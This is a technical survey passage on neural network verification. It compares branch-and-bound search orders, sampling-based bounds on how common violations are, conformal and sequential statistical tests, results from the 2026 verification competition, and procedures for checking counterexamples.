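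Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, order the pieces inside branch and bound. Their tool, ABONN, prefers pieces with a high upper bound on the score. It also prefers pieces that have been through many splits, because a positive bound there is less likely to be the result of loose relaxation. With K ReLUs in the network, the value of a piece is

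½ · (number of splits)/K + ½ · (its upper bound)/(highest upper bound).

In the ABONN paper's small example, the first split gives halves with upper bounds of 2.52 and 2.65. Plain branch and bound works through both halves, while ABONN starts with the second and finds a counterexample one split later, so it needs five bound computations instead of seven.

A search that always took the highest value could spend all its time in one unproductive branch. ABONN therefore uses a rule from Monte Carlo tree search that adds a bonus for rarely visited branches. The value itself comes from the computed bound, rather than from the random trials that give Monte Carlo tree search its name.

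Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems for handwritten digits and small colour images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It solved 397, against 230 for branch and bound in breadth-first order and 249 for αβ-CROWN, a verifier that has won the annual competition. All of the gain over breadth-first order came from the colour images, since on the digits ABONN solved 149 problems and the breadth-first version 154. The largest speed-up over breadth-first order on digits was 15.2 times. On colour images it was 24.7 times according to the paper's summary, although the main text mentions 20 to 80 times.

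*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a tool that uses the same two criteria. One version always follows the more promising branch. The other imitates simulated annealing, often picking a branch at random early on and doing so less often as the search proceeds. Because of the random choices, a second run may find a counterexample that the first one missed within the time limit.

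Of 690 problems, the greedy version solved 539 and the annealing version 510, compared with 343 for NeuralSAT (a verifier based on logic solving), 307 for αβ-CROWN and 276 for breadth-first order. The greedy version was up to 81 times as fast as breadth-first order, but the median speed-up was only 2.2 times. On the two digit networks the median was close to 1, and in the worst case Oliva took about 50 times as long as breadth-first order. Zhang and colleagues ran all the tools on a machine with an eight-core processor, which may understate αβ-CROWN's performance because it can make good use of graphics cards.

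BMiner, introduced in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), saves time on proofs instead. As branch and bound splits one ReLU after another, the upper bound along a branch usually falls until it reaches zero, which finishes the branch. The paper calls the depth at which this happens the verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every depth up to that point, while BMiner skips some of these computations by splitting several ReLUs at once.

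The simpler version of BMiner moves ahead 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on splits until the bound reaches zero, then finds the exact depth by bisection. The faster version extrapolates from how quickly the bound is falling. If the bound is 6 at the start and 4 after two splits, it is falling by 1 per split, so BMiner tries depth 6 next. The branches it passed go back on the list, which keeps the proof complete. The bound can rise after a split, because αβ-CROWN optimises its relaxation afresh for every piece and sometimes gets a worse one. The bound never rose along at least 97% of branches on four of the five test networks, and along 72% on the fifth.

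Averaged over each network's problems, the extrapolating version took 17 to 29% less time than αβ-CROWN, and the simpler one about 4% less on most networks. On the least favourable problem, extrapolation overshot and took 16.7% longer. Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva on their 500 problems:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 328 |
| αβ-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 371 |
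| BMiner, extrapolating | 373 | 12 | 385 |

Oliva solved far more problems than αβ-CROWN in the 2025 test but fewer in the 2026 test, on networks of the same designs. This is probably because most of the solved problems in the 2026 set are true properties, which have no counterexamples to find early. Oliva still found over six times as many violations as αβ-CROWN, so the best order depends on whether the property is true, which is what the user is trying to find out.

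### Exponential growth, timeouts and loose bounds

In the worst case, each ReLU that can be on or off doubles the number of pieces. Forty such units can produce about 10¹² pieces, which would take 35 years to check at a thousand per second. No choice of order avoids this when the property holds and the bounds stay too loose until nearly every unit is fixed.

How soon the growth becomes a problem depends on the property as well as the network. Carlini and colleagues also measured distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which requires an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. On the ordinary network, Reluplex then finished only 6 of 90 cases, compared with 38 under the original distance measure, partly because the search also had to start from larger distances. With the original measure, it finished 81 of 90 on the adversarially trained network of the same size. They suspected that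 fewer ReLUs switch between on and off in the adversarially trained network, but found no significant difference and left the effect unexplained.

Incomplete methods avoid the exponential growth by not splitting, and they return "unknown" when their bound is too loose. In one of the tests by Guo and colleagues, DeepZ proved robustness for all 100 images at the smallest perturbation. It proved 89 at 15 times that size, 29 at 25 times and none at 35 times. Some of the other images may have had counterexamples, but DeepZ doesn't show which. Even a successful proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounding.

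A complete verifier that runs out of time is in the same position. The greedy version of Oliva left 151 of its 690 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and the better version of BMiner left 115 of 500. An interrupted run can still be useful, because every bound it has computed remains valid. When Reluplex timed out, the binary search had often already found a closer counterexample than the gradient attack had, and any distance it had ruled out remained excluded.

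## What a random sample without violations proves

When a verifier runs out of time, random sampling can still limit how common violations are. Let p be the share of the region's volume that they fill. One point drawn uniformly at random misses them with probability 1 − p, so N independent points all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. If violations filled that share or more, at least 95% of samples of this size would contain one. After a sample without violations, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below this value. It takes 300 points to get below 1% and about three million to get below one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

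The 95% confidence level applies to the procedure, which gives a wrong bound at most one time in 20. That guarantee no longer holds if someone keeps drawing new samples until one contains no violations.

The formula does not include the number of inputs, so although a million points hardly cover a region with 784 inputs, they limit p as tightly there as on the unit square.

### A small share can be easy to reach

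A quantified property can be false however small p is. If we lower the bump's peak from 1 to 0.501 and leave its base unchanged, the violations, where the output exceeds 0.5, fill about one part in 3.1 million of the square. A million random points have a 73% chance of missing every violation. If they do, the resulting bound, p below three in a million, is correct even though the property is false.

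The slope still covers 8% of the square. From anywhere on it, PGD reaches a violation within ten steps if the step size starts at 0.1 and halves after each step. With 36 random starts, there is a 95% chance that at least one lands on the slope, so PGD needs at most 360 steps to find a violation with that probability. Random sampling needs about 9.4 million points for the same chance.

The earlier example with the average of 100 inputs is more extreme. Violations fill at most about one part in 10¹⁴ of the region, yet PGD reaches them from any start.

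### Why the bound fails for quasi-random points

Multiplying the probabilities of N misses requires independent points, but Sobol points follow a fixed rule. The first coordinate of each of the first 1,024 points is a multiple of 1/1,024. Suppose a property holds only in thin vertical strips around those values, which together cover 1% of the square. None of the 1,024 points is a violation, so the formula would put p below 0.3%, when it is actually 99%. Such a network is contrived, but the formula holds for every network when the points are independent. For the same reason, SobolBox's "high-confidence" answers have no statistical confidence level.

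Randomising the quasi-random points restores an error estimate. In Cranley and Patterson's 1976 version, one random vector shifts all the points, and any coordinate that passes 1 wraps around to 0. Each shifted point is uniformly distributed, so the fraction of points that are violations equals p on average. Points within a run still depend on each other, so the error has to be estimated from several runs with independent shifts. If five runs give 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2%, the estimate is 2.0%, with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points (the standard deviation of the runs divided by √5).

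If no run finds a violation, the estimates and their standard error are all zero, so the standard error is useless as a measure of uncertainty. The basic bound still applies, but each run counts as only one sample. Ten runs of 1,024 points without a violation show only that p is below 26%, while 10,240 independent points without one would show that it is below 0.03%. No better bound holds in general because the violations can form strips like those above, where each shift puts either all 1,024 points in violation or none of them. Shifted points are therefore good for estimating a share of violations that is not too small, but independent points give a tighter upper bound when no violation turns up.

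### Multilevel splitting

If p is 10⁻¹⁰, a 95% chance of hitting a single violation takes 30 billion random points. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such shares with multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s that replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones:

1. Draw N random points and compute their scores.
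2. Set a level that the best tenth of the points reach. If it is above zero, use zero instead.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of points at or above the level.
4. Discard the points below the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Take each copy on a random walk of M steps. Accept a step only if the point stays in the region and at or above the level.
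6. Return to step 2 with the new points. When the level reaches zero, the running estimate is the estimate of p. If it drops below a chosen floor first, return zero.

A share of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about ten rounds, or roughly 90 million queries at the study's main settings of N = 10,000 and M = 1,000.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier could settle all 500 of its properties, and 172 were false. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ points found no violations for eight of these, while splitting found violations for all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds and a plain sampling run about three minutes. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling where violations were common enough to compare the two.

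Any violation it finds is a real counterexample, but a result of zero has no confidence level. The theory behind the estimate assumes that the random walks sample perfectly and that no large part of the region shares a single score. The bump breaks the second assumption. Only 8% of the square is on the slope, so the best tenth of the points includes some from the plain, and the level never rises above −0.5. Keeping the best twentieth would fix this, but only someone who already knew the shape would know to do it. The survivors can also gather on a broad hill and miss a narrow peak elsewhere.

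### Sequential tests and exact counts

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool that attaches a confidence level to its answer. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. "Yes" means that p is at most θ + η, and "no" means that p is above θ. If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

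The obvious approach is to estimate p to within η/2, which takes 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO tries cheaper tests first:

1. Draw just enough points to tell a share near zero from a share of θ. If the share is clearly low, answer "yes".
2. Draw just enough to tell a share of θ + η from a very high one. If it is clearly high, answer "no".
3. Otherwise, halve both intervals towards the threshold and test again with fresh points. Each test uses up part of δ, so that the total error probability stays within δ.
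4. When the intervals are as narrow as η, test θ against θ + η directly.

With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and a true share of 0.3, PROVERO answers "no" after 4,246 samples. The only assumption is that the samples are independent, which rules out Sobol points. The tests covered 38 networks, including these:

| Networks | Hidden units | θ | η | Average samples per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 digit classifiers | 3,010 to 88,500 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 80,424 |
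| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 15.1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 657,885 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 16.4 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 644,737 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 32.3 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 664,397 |

PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases. ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, ran out of time on all the ImageNet networks. On the digit classifiers, it was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the perturbation exceeded 0.05.

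In the digit test, the tolerance is ten times the threshold, so "yes" means the share of violations is at most 0.11%, not 0.01%. If no sample is a violation, the basic bound gives the same limit with 99% confidence after about 4,200 points. PROVERO's extra samples are useful when a few violations turn up, because it can still decide whether there are too many.

An earlier tool, NPAQ, estimates the number of violations using the network's weights. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta, Shen and colleagues translate the network and the property into a logical formula. Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. NPAQ instead splits the formula's solutions at random into small groups, counts one group with a logic solver and scales up. Its error is a chosen percentage of the true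 count, so the estimate stays meaningful when violations are extremely rare, and the running time does not depend on how rare they are. However, NPAQ handles only networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and the largest one tested had about 51,000 parameters.

### Conformal guarantees in NNV and n2v

Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and its Python successor n2v, include a method based on conformal inference, which turns a random sample into a range that will contain most future values. According to the tool's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, NNV's version scales better to large networks and inputs but provides "only probabilistic guarantees". It comes from work on segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. In its basic form, it works like this:

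1. Run the network on a first random sample of inputs. Record each output's average and its largest deviation from that average.
2. Draw m fresh inputs. For each, divide every output's deviation by the largest one from step 1, and keep the highest ratio.
3. Sort these m ratios and take one near the top, such as the second highest.
4. Widen or narrow every output's range by that ratio. The ranges together form a box.

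*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses m = 8,000 and the second-highest ratio. On average, eight of the 8,000 ratios are in the top 0.1% of possible ratios. The second highest falls below that range only if at most one of the 8,000 is in it, which has a probability of 0.3%. So with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the same distribution give outputs inside the box. If the box contains no violating output, p is at most 0.1% with the same confidence; otherwise, the result is "unknown".

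Taking the highest ratio gives 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 99.97% confidence, the same as the basic bound. For a single property chosen in advance, checking the 8,000 inputs directly would give the same guarantee, so the box adds nothing. The box is useful when there are many outputs and nobody knows beforehand which ones will be safe. A street scene of 720 by 960 pixels has 691,200 labels. If each label had its own guarantee with a failure rate of 0.1%, the rates would add up to far more than 100%. The conformal guarantee covers all the certified pixels jointly, so for at least 99.9% of random perturbations, every certified pixel keeps its label.

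With 12 possible classes per pixel, the box has 8.3 million dimensions and is usually too loose to certify much. NNV cites a method from *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues. The method trains a small network to imitate the large one, computes a proven range for the small network and uses conformal inference only for the difference between the two. With 200,000 samples, it can cover 99.99% of inputs with 99.9999% confidence. It failed when many pixels could vary, so a later method replaces the small network with weighted averages of outputs already seen. The later method took 18 minutes per street scene on average.

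A conformal result allows exceptions, so it cannot support a "holds" answer in the competition. Neither NNV nor n2v is on the list of tools with incorrect answers, but a tool that wrongly answers "holds" is listed only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Probability or worst case

Researchers disagree about whether p is a useful measure of safety. Webb and colleagues argue that it is, using the example of a classifier that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly have some violations and be too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to use it. A counterexample alone does not show whether the network fails on one input in a billion or on half of them. In the PROVERO paper, Baluta and colleagues add that proposed road-safety standards are stated as failure rates.

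One objection is that an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. Webb and colleagues accept this, and say that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more when there is an effective adversary. The violations may even have probability zero under the chosen distribution. Baluta and colleagues reply that p at least tracks the strength of attacks. For each image, they found the largest perturbation at which p stays below 0.1% and compared it with the smallest at which PGD succeeds. The correlation averaged 0.86 across the networks, but was only 0.58 for Inception-v3. This supports using p for rough comparisons between networks, but a correlation doesn't limit what an attacker can do to a particular image. Ranking networks by p can also give the opposite order to ranking them by distance to the closest counterexample, since one network may have many distant violations and another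 a few close ones.

Even without an attacker, p depends on the input distribution, and most of these studies use a uniform one because it is simple. If real inputs to the lowered bump cluster in a square of side 0.02 around its centre, violations are 2,500 times as common as under uniform sampling, or about one in 1,250. The number of failures also depends on how heavily the network is used. At a billion inputs a day, a p of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. So p is a good measure of safety when inputs arise by chance and the sampling distribution resembles the real one, but it can't replace a worst-case proof when someone can choose the input.

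Random samples can support a worst-case guarantee for a modified classifier, though not for the original network. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label the network gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and at least 75% of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed classifier returns that label for every input within a Euclidean distance of 0.169. The method uses sampling only to estimate the 75%, so the guarantee has a confidence level, but it covers every input within that distance.

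Hashemi and colleagues compared their conformal method with two smoothing methods on street scenes. The smoothing methods left between 5 and 39% of pixels undecided, depending on the method and settings, and the conformal method left less than 0.08%. The researchers point out that the guarantees differ. The smoothing guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball, while the conformal guarantee allows labels to change for up to 1% of random perturbations, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

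## Choosing a search: results on shared benchmarks

Most of the studies so far used their own networks, machines and time limits, so their speeds and success rates are hard to compare. The annual verification competition runs every tool on the same problems. In 2026 its main track had 13 tools and 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

A correct "holds" or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, with no bonus for speed. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, and they count a negative total as zero. They then add up the scores from the 24 benchmarks, so a benchmark with 1,080 instances counts as much as one with 12.

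αβ-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, the baseline that runs PGD and then one round of bound propagation, came ninth with 665. SobolBox, which combines Sobol points with particle swarms and L-BFGS-B, came twelfth with 451, after finishing last of seven in 2025 according to Kaulen and colleagues.

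These totals mix proofs with counterexamples, so they say little about which search is better. The counterexamples have to be counted separately.

### Sampling and PGD on the same machine

SobolBox and SuperSimple both ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, so they can be compared fairly. The table takes its results from Ladner and colleagues and covers all 11 benchmarks on which SobolBox has a result. αβ-CROWN and Vibecheck both used a graphics card, and each found every known violation in the table.

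| Benchmark | Inputs | Known violations | SobolBox | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL (lattice networks) | 2 | 12 | 12 | no result |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 42 | 38 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 12 | 10 | no result |
| SAT ReLU (logical formulas) | 2 to 100 | 50 | 49 | 34 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 662 | 203 | 662 |
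| ml4acopf (power grids) | 22 to 402 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400 to 800 | 17 | 17 | no result |
| Distribution shift (digits) | 792 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| MetaRoom (indoor images) | 5,376 | 6 | 4 | no result |

The organisers leave a tool out of a benchmark's results if it timed out on every instance. The four missing results for SuperSimple may have a technical cause, since PGD should find at least some violations with two inputs. They are therefore not evidence against PGD.

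SobolBox wins or draws six of the seven benchmarks with results for both tools. The results on ACAS Xu and safeNLP are consistent with sampling winning when there are few inputs and PGD when there are many, but SobolBox also did well on three benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Other differences between the tools and between the benchmarks may also have affected the results.

### ACAS Xu: common violations

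On ACAS Xu, SobolBox probably found all 42 violations with its Sobol points alone. It checks these points before it starts the optimizers, and each counterexample took less than half a second after subtracting startup time. On the remaining instances, the optimizers ran for about a minute without finding another violation, and SobolBox took about 65 to 69 seconds to answer "holds".

SobolBox appears to have found every violation that SuperSimple found, plus four more. If the instances follow the order worked out earlier, the four are property 2 on networks 1_6, 4_1 and 5_7, and property 8 on network 2_9. FFN, Das and Mohalik's box-shrinking search, needed about 70,000 samples on 1_6 and 23,000 on 2_9. SobolBox found both violations in under half a second, so its first pass probably covers many thousands of points.

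Its five misses include property 2 on network 5_3 and property 7 on network 1_9, the two violations also missing from FFN's list. Both searches, which use only the network's outputs, thus had trouble with these two violations, whereas αβ-CROWN found all five in about half a second or less.

### safeNLP: a clear slope and a short time limit

The largest gap is on safeNLP, where SobolBox found 31% of the violations and SuperSimple found all of them. Each property requires a network to put every point of a box in a 30-dimensional space of sentence representations in the same class.

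The time limit partly explains this. safeNLP allows 20 seconds per instance, and SobolBox needed more than a minute to complete its optimization on ACAS Xu. If it needs a similar amount of time on safeNLP, most of its 203 counterexamples there came from the Sobol points. It also gave no "holds" answers on safeNLP, as expected if the later stages never finished.

The number of inputs also matters, because random points land high on a slope less often as inputs are added. Suppose the score depends on the average of inputs that each run from −1 to 1. With five inputs, about 2.5% of random points have an average above 0.5. With 30 inputs, fewer than one in a million do, although about 1% still exceed 0.25. With many inputs, random sampling therefore finds violations that begin a short way up the slope but misses those that begin nearer the corner. PGD reaches both within a few steps.

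The safeNLP networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so the gradient at one point is a fair guide to how the network behaves in the rest of a small box. A longer time limit would probably help SobolBox considerably, since L-BFGS-B can estimate a gradient on such a small network with 31 queries. The result fairly measures how well Sobol points work with 30 inputs, but not how well SobolBox works as a whole.

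### SAT ReLU and ml4acopf: the benchmark decides

The even spread of Sobol points explains little of SobolBox's lead on SAT ReLU. The networks encode logical formulas, and a second output rules out any input with a coordinate strictly between 0 and 1 by turning positive. The counterexamples are therefore isolated corners of the box, which ordinary Sobol points almost never hit.

SobolBox probably used its mode for binary inputs, which never returns "holds", since it returned no such result on SAT ReLU. This mode rounds the Sobol points to corners and then runs a discrete optimizer that flips coordinates. Rounding alone would not be enough for the larger formulas. A random corner satisfies a three-variable clause with probability 7/8, so only about one corner in 10²³ satisfies a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. SobolBox benefited from searching where violations could lie, with an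 optimizer suited to those places. PGD searches the inside of the box, where no counterexample exists. SuperSimple still found 34 counterexamples, but the organisers penalised another 14 of its answers.

The three-to-nothing result on ml4acopf is largely due to the benchmark's design. Its designers tuned the instances to resist simple PGD, the only search SuperSimple uses. Six known violations are also too few for a firm conclusion.

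### Many inputs, few of which vary

The input counts in the table make two benchmarks look harder than they are. Networks in the distribution-shift benchmark take a 784-pixel digit image and eight numbers that describe how to distort it. Each property fixes the image, so only eight of the 792 inputs vary. In Collins RUL, the robustness properties vary between 2 and 16 of the 400 to 800 sensor readings. SobolBox matched the best tools on both benchmarks, but it searched far fewer dimensions than the input counts suggest.

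In MetaRoom, by contrast, each of the 5,376 colour values has its own range. Sobol points cannot cover a box with that many dimensions, but SobolBox still found four of the six violations, probably because violating points fill a large share p of those boxes.

The number of inputs alone is a poor guide to which search to use. Sampling works when p is not much smaller than one over the number of samples, and PGD works when a clear slope leads to a violation. With few inputs, the violations that PGD can reach are often common enough for sampling to find too, which is why sampling seems to suit small networks.

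SobolBox has no results on the standard image classifiers, where PGD is hard to beat. SuperSimple found all 33 known violations on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, all 29 on the malware benchmark, 126 of 127 on the CORA team's benchmark and 35 of 39 on TinyImageNet. On a benchmark of classifiers with certified training, it found 11, as many as αβ-CROWN. These figures count only violations that some tool found. On CIFAR-100, αβ-CROWN left 40 of the 200 instances undecided, and some of those may have violations that every search missed.

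### Credit for "holds" without a proof

SobolBox also received credit for 204 of its unsound "holds" answers. Of these, 115 were on ACAS Xu, 59 on LinearizeNN, 20 on TLL, nine on cGAN and one on Collins RUL. Without them, its score on the ten benchmarks other than cGAN would drop from 451 to about 227.

Proofs from other verifiers show that at least 203 of the 204 were right. Several complete verifiers settled every instance of the other four benchmarks, and αβ-CROWN proved eight of the nine true properties on cGAN. SobolBox's own run could not establish this, because it would have looked the same if it had missed a narrow violation.

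SobolBox's two penalties on cGAN show how close this is to guessing. They reduced its score from 190 points to −110. Of the benchmark's 21 instances, 12 are violated. SobolBox got credit for nine "holds" answers and ten counterexamples, so both penalties were for violated instances. The organisers list false "holds" answers and invalid counterexamples under one heading, so each penalty could have been for either error. If both were for false "holds" answers, two of the 11 "holds" answers SobolBox gave on this benchmark were wrong.

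Under these rules, a tool that answers "holds" without a sound proof still gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times out of 16, because one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. A wrong "holds" also draws no penalty unless another tool produces a counterexample. In an extreme case, the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT answered "holds" on all 200 instances and received full marks, while αβ-CROWN could prove only 123. The benchmark excludes instances that PGD can break, so other tools had little chance of finding a counterexample to ACT's answers. All 200 answers may be correct, but the absence of a penalty is weak evidence for that, since ACT drew penalties on seven of the eight violated instances in the distribution-shift benchmark.

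### Networks that control a physical system

The properties so far concern a single pass through a network. When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which becomes part of the network's next input. Each query therefore runs a whole simulation, and the search varies the signals fed into that simulation. The score measures how close the simulated run came to breaking a requirement on behavior over time.

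*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares falsifiers on such systems. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, of up to 1,500 simulations each. In one system, a neural network holds a levitating magnet at a reference position, which can take three successive values between 1 and 3. Whenever the magnet is more than 0.005 plus 3% of the reference value away from the reference, it must return to within that distance in two time units and stay there for one more. A second version of the requirement allows 4%, which makes violations harder to find.

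| Tool | Method | 3% version | 4% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Independent points | 10 runs, 277 | 4 runs, 358 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimization | 10 runs, 76 | 0 runs |
| ForeSee | Tree search with CMA-ES | 10 runs, 127 | 5 runs, 809 |
| Part-X | Splitting with local statistical models | 10 runs, 146 | no result |
| GLLMPro | Proposals from a language model | 10 runs, 158 | 10 runs, 170 |
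| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on a partly hand-made score | 10 runs, 53 | no result |

Each cell gives the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in them. ATheNA needed the fewest simulations on the 3% version, but its developers wrote part of the score after studying the system, and the organisers' checker did not confirm its violations. Among the confirmed results, ConBO-LS needed the fewest. It begins with 100 sampled points, and its median was 83 simulations, so at least half of its runs ended before the optimization began. On the 4% version it failed every time, perhaps partly because it had to share one budget among all the requirements for the magnet.

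GLLMPro was the only tool that succeeded in all ten runs of the 4% version. It prompts GPT-5 for new inputs to try, giving it the requirement, the signal names and the scores so far. Its advantage can come from GPT-5's background knowledge, such as what a throttle does. On a requirement that limits a simulated car's speed, GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in every run, while random sampling failed in all ten runs.

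No tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network. The random baseline tested 15,000 independent points over ten runs without finding one, which shows with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 0.02% of the sampled input space. Part-X reports a tighter bound of 0.0027%, but derives it from its statistical models of the score. Part-X's bounds deserve caution, because for one requirement on a line of cars it found violations in all ten runs and still gave zero as the upper limit on their share.

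### What to run first, and for how long

These results support starting with a few thousand random points, whatever the network. This takes a second or less on a small network and is enough to find common violations. Independent points are preferable to Sobol points because a search that finds no violation still gives a bound on p. The highest-scoring points are also good starting points for the next search.

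NNV already works in this order, first trying a fixed number of simulated inputs and then computing increasingly exact output ranges until it has a proof or runs out of time. On ACAS Xu, each of its 47 counterexamples took between 7 and 8.5 seconds, while each proof took at least 17. The initial search therefore probably found all 47 violations, including the five that SobolBox missed.

What should follow depends on access to the network and on the score:

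| Situation | After the random points | If no violation turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Weights available, up to about ten varying inputs | A short PGD run | A verifier that splits the input box |
| Weights available, many varying inputs | PGD from many starts | A verifier that splits ReLUs |
| Weights available, but the gradient is zero or misleading | Square Attack for images, otherwise CMA-ES | A verifier that supports the network's layers |
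| Inputs must be 0 or 1 | A search that flips coordinates | A complete verifier |
| Only scores visible | Square Attack for images, otherwise CMA-ES | The bound on p |
| Each query is a long simulation | Bayesian optimization | The bound on p |

The third row matters for the traffic-sign classifiers that round their internal values. SuperSimple has no result on them, Vibecheck found 22 violations, and αβ-CROWN found 36. No tool proved any property of these classifiers, so the results differed only because of the choice of search.

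When the weights are available, the search should usually be short. On CIFAR-100, with 100 seconds per instance, αβ-CROWN found each of its 33 counterexamples in less than 1.3 seconds, while most of its proofs took 15 seconds or more. On the classifiers with certified training, its counterexamples took between 2 and 56 seconds, while some proofs took about eight minutes. A reasonable rule of thumb is therefore to spend about 1% of a fixed time budget on random points, 10% on PGD or another directed search, and the rest on a complete verifier, although the competition did not test different splits. With several processors, the search and the proof can run in parallel.

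A longer search makes sense when a violation is likely, for example when a network is new or someone has just written the requirement by hand. Even then, changing the method is usually better than extending the run, since doubling a random sample only halves the bound on p and new PGD starts do not correct a misleading gradient. When only a few inputs vary, there is little reason to delay the proof, because αβ-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the 116-second limit.

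## Checking a counterexample and testing the search

A single run of the network is enough to check a reported counterexample. The search may have used rescaled inputs, a modified network and a score instead of the requirement, so the check should go back to the original property:

1. Convert the input back to the units in which the property states its limits. In the scaled box for ACAS Xu property 2, for example, an own speed of 0.47 stands for 1,167 feet per second.
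2. Compare every value with its limits exactly, without a tolerance.
3. Run the original network on the input in a fixed software environment. Ignore any output that the search reported.
4. Check the logical requirement on the new output, not the score.

Rounding alone can push an input out of the region. The scaled lower limit for own speed is 0.45. Networks usually work with 32-bit numbers, and the one closest to 0.45 is about 0.449999988. A search that moves the speed to its lower limit, as the projection in PGD often does, can therefore return an input just outside the region. The next 32-bit number up, about 0.450000018, is inside.

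The requirement is also easy to misread. In the competition's files, the conditions describe a counterexample, so an input that meets all of them violates the property. A program that treats them as the property itself gets every answer backwards. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the file format had no well-defined syntax, and each tool's parser accepted slightly different files. The version released in 2026 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers.

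### Why the 2026 competition dropped its input tolerance

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small fixed amount. This tolerance can make a true property count as false. Suppose a network outputs 2x for an input x between 0 and 0.5, and the output must not exceed 1. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = 0.50005 counts as inside the region, and its output of 1.0001 counts as a violation. The rules would then accept both one tool's proof of the property and another tool's counterexample to it.

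In 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input themselves, with fixed versions of the software, and applied these rules:

| Input | Output in the organisers' run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the limits | Violates the requirement | Full points, and a penalty for any tool that answered "holds" |
| Exactly within the limits | Within 0.0001 of violating it | Full points, but no penalty for other tools |
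| Exactly within the limits | Further from violating it | Penalty |
| Outside the limits | Any | Penalty |

A near miss can still earn points on a true property, but a tool that proved the property no longer loses 150 points as a result. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might fall into a different class with other software or on another processor. Using the same software every time makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on that software.

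Failing to check counterexamples can greatly lower a tool's score, as happened to Agate, a new tool that came last. The organisers counted 955 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and accepted none of its counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid and contributed to the poor result. On safeNLP, Agate drew 661 penalties, one fewer than the number of known violations, so the search itself probably worked much of the time.

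The bug may not explain every penalty. Agate received 15 penalties on the power-grid benchmark, at least eight of them on properties that αβ-CROWN proved, so it probably also reported violations that don't exist. Reading each finished file back in and running the network once on the input it contains would have exposed both problems before the competition.

### Rounding errors and "proved" properties

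Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs. Most verifiers analyse an idealised network without rounding, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues is the wrong target.

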